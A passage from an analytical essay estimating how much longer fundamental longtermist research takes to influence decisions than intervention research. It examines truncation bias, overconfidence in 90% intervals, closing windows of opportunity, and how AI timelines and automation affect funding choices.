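Truncation would limit how much data on past projects could help. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) describes the same problem in an epidemic. If someone falls ill near the end of the study period, researchers see how long they took to reach hospital only if they got there quickly.

Suppose fundamental projects take 30 years on average to pay off and intervention projects take 10, and that each project still waiting is equally likely to pay off in any year. All of them start at the same time, and someone later averages the lags of those that have already paid off. After *T* years, the average they find for projects with a true average of *m* years is

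observed average = *m* − *T* ÷ (*e*^(*T* ÷ *m*) − 1)

| Years observed | Fundamental | Intervention | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 years | 4.2 years | 0.5 years |
| 20 | 8.9 years | 6.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 40 | 15.7 years | 9.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 60 | 20.6 years | 9.9 years | 10.8 years |
| 100 | 26.3 years | 10.0 years | 16.3 years |

If projects all start together and are followed for 20 years, a true gap of 20 years looks like a gap of 2. After 60 years, it still looks only about half its true size. If projects instead start at an even rate throughout the 20 years, the apparent gap shrinks to 1.2 years, because the later ones have had less time to produce benefits. It would be smaller still in a growing field, where recent projects make up more of the total.

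A gap of 2 years would also be hard to distinguish from chance. With 20 successes of each kind, random variation would typically shift the difference between the averages by about 1.7 years. Longtermist research has far fewer well-documented cases, and most are under 25 years old, so the quick successes among them are only weak evidence against a gap of 20 years.

The bias would be much smaller if somebody had kept a list of every project from the beginning. Charniga and colleagues distinguish truncated data, which leave out unfinished cases, from censored data, which show that a case began but hasn't finished. A collection of success stories is truncated. A list of all the projects a funder supported is censored, but dropping the unfinished projects makes it truncated too.

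With the full list, a simple calculation gives the true average in this example. Of 100 fundamental projects, about 49 have paid off within 20 years, with an average lag of 8.9 years, and the other 51 have each gone 20 years without paying off.

estimated average lag = total years waited ÷ number of pay-offs = (49 × 8.9 + 51 × 20) ÷ 49 ≈ 30 years

The 30-year estimate works only because every project in the example eventually pays off. If the 51 unfinished projects never do, the true average among successes is 8.9 years and the estimate is far too high. After 20 years the two cases could look much the same, so it is hard to tell slow research from failed research even with a complete list of projects.

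### Lags traced back from successes

One can avoid truncation by choosing pay-offs and tracing each one back to the research behind it, since every lag in the sample has then finished. But the result depends on how the amount of research has changed over time. In a growing field there are more recent projects available to be the source of any pay-off, which makes the traced lags shorter. If the number of projects started each year grows at a steady rate *r*, the example above gives

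traced average = *m* ÷ (1 + *r* × *m*)

| Change in projects started per year | Fundamental | Intervention | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing by 5% | 12 years | 6.7 years | 5.3 years |
| Constant | 30 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Shrinking by 2% | 75 years | 12.5 years | 62.5 years |

Most sciences have grown over the past century, so studies that trace successes backwards may understate the gap. Charniga and colleagues recommend starting from the first event and following cases forward, because estimates made that way are generally easier to correct.

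Tracing backwards can also exaggerate lags by any amount, because research builds on earlier research. The DART test depended on Newton's laws of motion, published in 1687, so its lag could be counted as 335 years, or longer if traced to the astronomers whose observations Newton used. One study in the review of medical time lags did something like this for the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and got a lag of 306 years.

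The choice of starting date affects the measured delay more for fundamental research than for intervention research. A study of one food usually has an obvious beginning, when somebody first proposed the food, whereas an estimate of the chance of famine draws on centuries of work in meteorology, farming and statistics. If a historian traces the estimate back 100 years and the food study back 10, the 90-year gap may come entirely from where the historian chose to stop.

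A fixed limit on how far back to look prevents this, but it hides any lag longer than the limit, as in Project Hindsight. A better rule is to include earlier research only if the pay-off would have come noticeably later without it. This is hard to judge for old research, because other people would often have made the same discovery within a few years.

There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. In technology and medicine, where the measured gaps are mostly between zero and about 13 years, different studies probably have different biases. The true gaps could be somewhat larger than measured, especially for research whose most important uses took more than 20 years. But using truncation to argue for a 50-year gap requires some evidence that very long lags exist, because truncated data would look much the same without them.

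### Averages and single projects

Because Aird's interval concerns averages, a particular fundamental project could still pay off before a particular intervention project. To see how often that might happen, suppose the lags of both kinds of research are lognormal, with a median of 20 years for fundamental projects and 9 for intervention projects. Suppose also that the log standard deviation is 1 for both, so about two thirds of fundamental projects take between 7 and 54 years and about two thirds of intervention projects take between 3 and 24. If someone picks one project of each kind at random, and the two lags are independent, the chance that the fundamental project pays off first is

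Φ(ln(9 ÷ 20) ÷ √(1² + 1²)) ≈ 29%

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The difference between the average lags is 18 years, close to the mean of Aird's interval on the lognormal reading. Yet the fundamental project is faster in more than a quarter of pairs.

Changing the spread while keeping the medians the same has a surprising effect:

| Log standard deviation of both lags | Gap between the averages | Fundamental project pays off first |
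|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 years | 13% |
| 1 | 18 years | 29% |
| 1.5 | 34 years | 35% |

As the spread in payoff times increases, the gap between the averages grows, but the fundamental project also pays off first more often. The gap grows because a few very slow projects raise the average a lot, and the slowest ones are in fundamental research. The fundamental project pays off first more often because a wider spread makes the payoff times of the two kinds of research overlap more. So the gap in averages can be very large even when a fundamental project is only somewhat more likely to be the slower of the two.

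Individual cases are poor evidence about the average. Nuclear winter research reached a head of government much faster than deworming research became a national programme, but even someone confident in an 18-year average gap should expect many pairs like that. They should also be careful about applying the average to a single grant. If the researchers already know which funder will use their finding and when, that is probably a better guide to the lag than whether the research is fundamental.

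The 29% figure is based on the assumption that the two lags are independent. If both projects depend on the same government taking an interest in catastrophes, their lags will tend to be long or short together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the lags, the fundamental project produces benefits first in only 21% of pairs.

### How far to trust a 90% interval

When people estimate a quantity by giving an interval, the interval is usually too narrow. To test whether expertise helps, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (*Overconfidence in interval estimates*, 2008) asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 40 quantities. Half the questions were about the university and half about the industry, so each group was expert on one half. About 40% of the intervals contained the true value. On questions about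 percentages, experts' intervals contained it 44% of the time and novices' intervals 41%.

The experts knew more, and the middle of their intervals was closer to the truth. But they gave narrower intervals on those questions, which cancelled most of the benefit. Other students, asked to predict the results, expected experts to be right about 75% of the time. Readers might make the same mistake with Aird, who had thought about related matters before writing his post. His knowledge is a reason to take the middle of his range seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe the range is wide enough.

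Evidence about how well people predict the time work will take is more relevant here than evidence from trivia questions about a university. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken describe an earlier experiment in which student programmers gave ranges that they were 98% confident would contain the effort small tasks required. Only 60% of the ranges did, and training raised this to about 70%. Jørgensen and colleagues found that the ranges given in real software projects were also much too narrow.

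Researchers who looked at more than 100 industrial projects think a lack of feedback makes it easy to stay overconfident. Only three of the projects had recorded estimated effort intervals and actual effort in a way that allowed a comparison. Somebody who estimates the gap between two kinds of research has even less feedback, because no forecaster has ever learned the right answer.

However, it isn't clear how much to widen Aird's interval. If his 90% interval warrants only 50% confidence, as is typical in these studies, and the distribution is lognormal with the same median, then the new 90% interval runs from about 2 months to nearly 700 years. Almost nobody would believe the upper end. The studies mostly show that people's intervals are too narrow given what they know, and an interval whose upper end is 30 times its lower end may already be wide enough, at least at the top.

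Measured overconfidence also depends on how researchers ask. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author describe a study in which people gave 80% intervals in two ways that should be equivalent. The intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people stated a range directly, and 57% of the time when they gave the lower and upper limits separately. *Wide of the Mark* found the opposite error for chance events with known probabilities, where people's distributions were too wide.

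How overconfident Aird is likely to be depends on how he arrived at his numbers, which he didn't describe. If he imagined a typical gap and added a margin on each side, the usual overconfidence is likely. If he separately considered how small and how large the gap could be, his overconfidence is probably less severe. In either case, the lower end of his interval seems more doubtful than the upper end, because his two reasons could fail together and the interval includes no gap below 2 years.

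A better way to elicit the estimate would be Haran's method, which divides all possible values into ranges and has people give a probability for each. Haran found that it reduced overconfidence and sometimes removed it. Using it here would mean asking for the probability that the gap is negative, 0 to 10 years, 10 to 20, 20 to 40, or longer. The answers would also show whether the estimate was meant as a lognormal or a normal distribution, because the two give very different probabilities for these ranges.

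The gap could be larger than estimated, because people often underestimate how long their work will take, as *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) explains. If someone guesses lags of 15 years for fundamental research and 5 for intervention research when the true lags are 30 and 10, the gap is 20 years, not 10. But if they underestimate both lags by the same number of years, their estimate of the gap is still correct. So it is unclear whether this error should change anyone's estimate of the gap much.

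### Agreement among longtermists

Aird's guess that most longtermists would broadly agree with him adds very little evidence, because he hadn't surveyed them and his example, Rozendal and colleagues, gave no number of years. In the discussion below their post, Kristoffersson said he hoped to deliver useful results "sooner rather than later", but warned that foundational research might need time. His comment supports some delay, but it is consistent with a delay of only three years.

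A survey would be better than a guess, but by less than the number of respondents might suggest. Many longtermists read the same posts and work with the same people, so a hundred similar answers could reflect one shared intuition. Even ten people who had followed particular projects from their start to a decision would be more informative.

### Separate judgements about the sign and the size

Any overall judgement depends on how well evidence from other fields applies to longtermist research. The gap may be similar to the one in technology and medicine. It may be smaller, because the researchers know the funders and the funders can act on general findings quickly. It may also be larger, because nobody has a commercial reason to follow up general findings about catastrophes.

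The table lists a weight for each possibility and the chance of various gaps under it, all based on judgement rather than measurement. The gap is the difference between the average time fundamental research takes to change a decision and the average time intervention research takes, counting only projects that eventually pay off.

| Possibility | Weight | Gap above zero | Gap above 10 years | Gap above 30 years |
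|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to technology and medicine | 50% | 85% | 30% | 3% |
| Smaller gap | 25% | 60% | 10% | 1% |
| Larger gap | 25% | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 81% | 35% | 9% |

About 80% confidence that fundamental research is slower on average seems reasonable. Most direct comparisons in other fields suggest that it is, and the need for follow-up is a plausible reason. Higher confidence is hard to justify because those studies didn't use Aird's distinction, and some of the gap they found may come from how they sorted the research. Aird's interval, on either reading, implies at least 96% confidence that the gap is positive, which is too high.

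The chance that the gap is longer than ten years is about 35%. Measured gaps only sometimes reach ten years, and many of them include time for developing a product, which doesn't apply when a funder changes its priorities. The estimate isn't lower mainly because a few extremely long lags could raise the average without appearing in any study.

The chance that the gap exceeds 30 years is about 10%. A gap that long would require either long waits before follow-up research in a large share of projects or lags of centuries in a small share. Either could happen, especially for research on catastrophes that governments don't expect soon. But the case for such a gap depends mostly on lags that nobody has observed, and although biases could be hiding them, that possibility isn't evidence that they exist.

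The estimated chance of a gap of several decades is also the most sensitive to the weights. If the possibility of a larger gap gets 50% and similarity to technology and medicine gets 25%, the chance that the gap is positive rises only from 81% to 84%. The chance that it exceeds ten years rises from 35% to 45%, and the chance that it exceeds 30 years rises from 9% to 16%, about the same as in the lognormal reading of Aird's interval. Someone who thinks that a lack of demand delays most longtermist research could therefore reasonably accept Aird's upper range but doubt his confidence that the gap is at least 2 years.

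## When the size of the gap affects what to fund

If a finding did as much good in 2060 as in 2030, a funder would have little reason to care how long it took. Aird gave three reasons why the earlier date might be better.

The first is pure time preference, or caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. Aird gave this very little weight, because most longtermists and moral philosophers reject it. He also thought that a low rate might not make a huge difference over 2 to 60 years. At 1% a year, a benefit 60 years away loses about 45% of its value. Cutting its value to a tenth would take a rate of nearly 4%.

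Second, people may have less leverage over the future later on, meaning that the same effort would do less to improve it. Aird gave perhaps 10–50% to each of three possibilities:

| Leverage over the future | Aird's credence | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Falls substantially, starting within a few decades | 10–50% | Notably favours intervention research |
| Falls substantially, starting between a few decades and a few centuries from now | 10–50% | Slightly favours intervention research |
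| Falls only slightly, stays about the same or rises for the next 1,000 years or so | 10–50% | Gives no reason to hurry |

Third, particular windows of opportunity may close even if general leverage stays the same. Aird's example was AI policy, where people may soon settle on principles and norms that are harder to influence afterwards. He thought this favoured intervention research only somewhat, because it wasn't clear how many windows would close within the years or decades that intervention research saves. Convergence Analysis also treats it as an open question which windows might exist and when they would open and close.

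### Whether the present is unusually influential

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) wrote that many longtermists he knew would probably give a probability above 30% to the idea that we are, though he found it very unlikely himself. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) defines a time's influence as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it.

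MacAskill starts from base rates. If a trillion trillion people are still to live, and someone assumes they could be any of them, their chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Only very strong evidence can overcome such a low starting probability, and the arguments about AI and extinction are informal. On MacAskill's figures, going from even 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes about three million times as much evidence as a well-run trial with a p-value of 0.05 provides.

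He also argues that an educated European in 1600 didn't know about most threats to humanity and couldn't have reduced them, so they would have done better to pass their money on to people today. If knowledge keeps growing, people today may have the same reason to pass money on to future generations.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that the base-rate argument assumes humanity will survive for a very long time, which people who think the present is dangerous doubt. If there is a 10% chance that the current generation is the last, the starting probability is at least ten trillion times higher than one in a million trillion. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. Research, for example, often does good by improving how other people spend their money later.

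A funder choosing between fundamental and intervention research needs to know whether leverage will fall during the gap, not whether this is the most influential time in history. MacAskill thinks the arguments that the present is special would plausibly apply just as well to any time in the next few centuries. If so, results in 2070 would be worth almost as much as results in 2040. But this concerns leverage in general, and governments can still settle the terms of a particular treaty within a decade, even in an ordinary century.

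### What a closing window costs

Suppose an opportunity closes at a constant yearly rate *h*, and research that pays off afterwards is worthless. A delay of *d* years then keeps this share of the value:

share kept = *e*^(−*hd*)

Fundamental research is the better choice only if it is worth more than *e*^(*hd*) times as much as intervention research when both arrive in time. The table uses gaps of 11 and 31 years, which are the medians under the two readings of Aird's interval.

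| Yearly closing rate | Share kept, 11-year gap | Times as valuable it must be | Share kept, 31-year gap | Times as valuable it must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1.1 | 73% | 1.4 |
| 5% | 58% | 1.7 | 21% | 4.7 |
| 10% | 33% | 3.0 | 4.5% | 22 |

At a rate of 1%, the size of the gap will rarely decide a grant. At 5% it easily could, because fundamental research that is three times as valuable as intervention research is the better choice if the gap is 11 years but not if it is 31. At 10%, a 31-year gap rules out nearly all fundamental research except what a funder thinks is more than 20 times as valuable, and few funders could be confident of that.

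MacAskill gives an example in which new evidence raises the chance of making the right decision from 60% to 80%. Fundamental research that improved one decision by that much would be worth waiting for only if the wait were shorter than ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6) ÷ *h*, which is 29 years when *h* is 1%, 6 years when it is 5% and 3 years when it is 10%. A finding that improved many decisions could be worth a much longer wait.

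The table probably overstates the value lost to delay. It assumes a single gap, but the real gap is uncertain. If the gap is equally likely to be 0 or 22 years, the average is still 11, but at a rate of 10% the share of value kept rises from 33% to 56%, because research that arrives without a delay loses nothing. Some of the value may also survive after the window closes. If half of it does, a 31-year delay at a rate of 5% keeps 61% of the value instead of 21%.

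A longer delay can lower the return on research even when the results aren't needed by a deadline. The estimated health return on British heart research fell from 13% to 6% a year when the assumed lag rose from 10 years to 25. Patients gain about as much in either case, but funders wait longer for it. If the money could otherwise earn 5% a year, the return MacAskill uses for investments, the research does better than investing by 8 percentage points with the shorter lag but by only 1 with the longer lag. This should matter even to longtermists who reject pure time preference, since invested money could pay for more work later.

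### Starting slow work early

A long lag can also be a reason to fund something sooner. If governments will decide on a treaty in 25 years, research with a 20-year lag has to start within 5 years, while research with a 9-year lag can wait for 16. Suppose a funder can pay for one of these projects now and the other in ten years:

| Order | Years until the two pay-offs | Fixed deadline in year 25 | Window closing at 5% a year |
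|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental first | 20 and 19 | Both in time | 0.75 projects in time on average |
| Intervention first | 9 and 30 | One in time | 0.86 projects in time on average |

The slow project should go first if the deadline is known and far enough away. If the window could close in any year, the fast project should go first unless the slow one is worth at least 1.7 times as much, the same threshold as before.

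In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered which kinds of work are most valuable early on. His main reason for delay is that it is hard to foresee which work will matter. Someone who spends a decade on one risk may discover that another was more important, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. But work that changes a field's direction, builds skills or attracts more people is worth more if done early, because all the later work benefits from it.

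On this argument, fundamental research should usually come before intervention research because much of it helps to set a field's direction. Its longer lag has little to do with this order. The argument that slow work must start early is closer to what Ord calls serial depth, where some stages of work can't begin until earlier ones are complete. He was less certain of this factor than of any other, and noted that examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most.

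Ord recommended more work on direction, skills and growth in the decade to 2024, with more of the research on specific risks to come later. Aird likewise expected that a gradual shift towards intervention research would often make sense as a field matures. Someone who accepts Ord's timetable should probably be making that shift by now.

### AI as a deadline

The timetable also depended on when the main risks would arrive. In 2014 Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. That July he gave the podcast host Rob Wiblin the same median, but said he couldn't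 rule out an arrival within nine months.

Other forecasters disagree, partly because they are predicting different events. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% interval from 2027 to sometime after 2050. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

Ord lists foundational research among the kinds of work that pay off only after a number of years. He puts the chance of transformative AI in the next five years at about 1 in 5, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That corresponds to a closing rate of about 4.5% a year. Interpolating between the dates in the forecasts gives rough figures for lags of 9 and 20 years, assuming that research is useless if AI arrives first:

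| Forecast | 9-year lag is in time | 20-year lag is in time | Times as valuable the slower research must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 34% | 15% | 2.3 |
| Ord | 61% | 43% | 1.4 |

On Kokotajlo's forecast, both kinds of research would probably come too late, so a funder who trusts it should look for work of either kind that produces benefits within about four years. Ord thinks that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2038, it may not arrive for many decades, so the 11-year gap matters less on his forecast than it does at a constant 5%.

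A piece of work may do more good if AI arrives soon, so the chance of finishing in time isn't the only consideration. Ord expects AI safety and governance to attract more people later, which makes direct work on them more valuable now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance that slower work comes too late. An early arrival may also be more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce, and it is easier to plan for because the world would still resemble today's.

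However, if AI arrived later, people would have time to train researchers, build organisations and learn which approaches work. A large sum is also easier to spend well over ten years than over two. Funders may therefore have less reason than experienced researchers to concentrate on an early arrival. On Ord's probabilities, arrival within five years would matter more than all the later cases combined only if a given effort did more than four times as much good in that case as in the later ones. He guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

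### What automated research would speed up

AI could also shorten the lags. Ord argued in 2014 for leaving specific research until later, partly because people might build tools that made it easier.

An AI system that could search the literature, run calculations and write up results would shorten both research and follow-up, including the wait before anyone notices a finding. It would shorten uptake much less, because election and budget cycles would take as long as before. Researchers running trials would also still have to wait for crops to grow or patients to recover.

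In the hypothetical example near the start, the food study took 3 years, follow-up 1 and uptake 6, against 5, 12 and 6 for the estimate of sun-blocking catastrophes. This is what happens if AI makes research five times as fast:

| Version | Fundamental lag | Intervention lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 23 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| All research is five times as fast | 9.4 years | 6.8 years | 2.6 years |
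| The food study, its follow-up and half the other follow-up are physical trials that don't speed up | 14.2 years | 10 years | 4.2 years |

Automation could therefore remove most of the gap and still leave both kinds of research slow to pay off. It would not remove any part of the gap that comes from officials being slower to act on general findings.

A speed-up would also weaken the case for starting slow work early. The catastrophe research needs 17 years before uptake can begin. If AI makes it five times as fast from year 10 onwards, research that starts now will be ready 11.4 years from now, and research that starts in year 10 will be ready 13.4 years from now. Funding the work ten years earlier would therefore bring the answer forward by only two years.

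But a speed-up that large may not come soon enough to help. Ord wants plans to pay off before transformative AI arrives, which he defines as the point when scientific progress doubles in speed. Longtermist research would be five times as fast before then only if AI sped it up much earlier than science as a whole. That could happen with conceptual work, which needs no laboratory. However, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the interview from July, says people often mistake AI research for just hill-climbing (making small changes that improve a result) or just programming. Research on the far future seems even less like either. It has few scores to measure progress by, so people might get answers from AI much faster without knowing which ones to act on.
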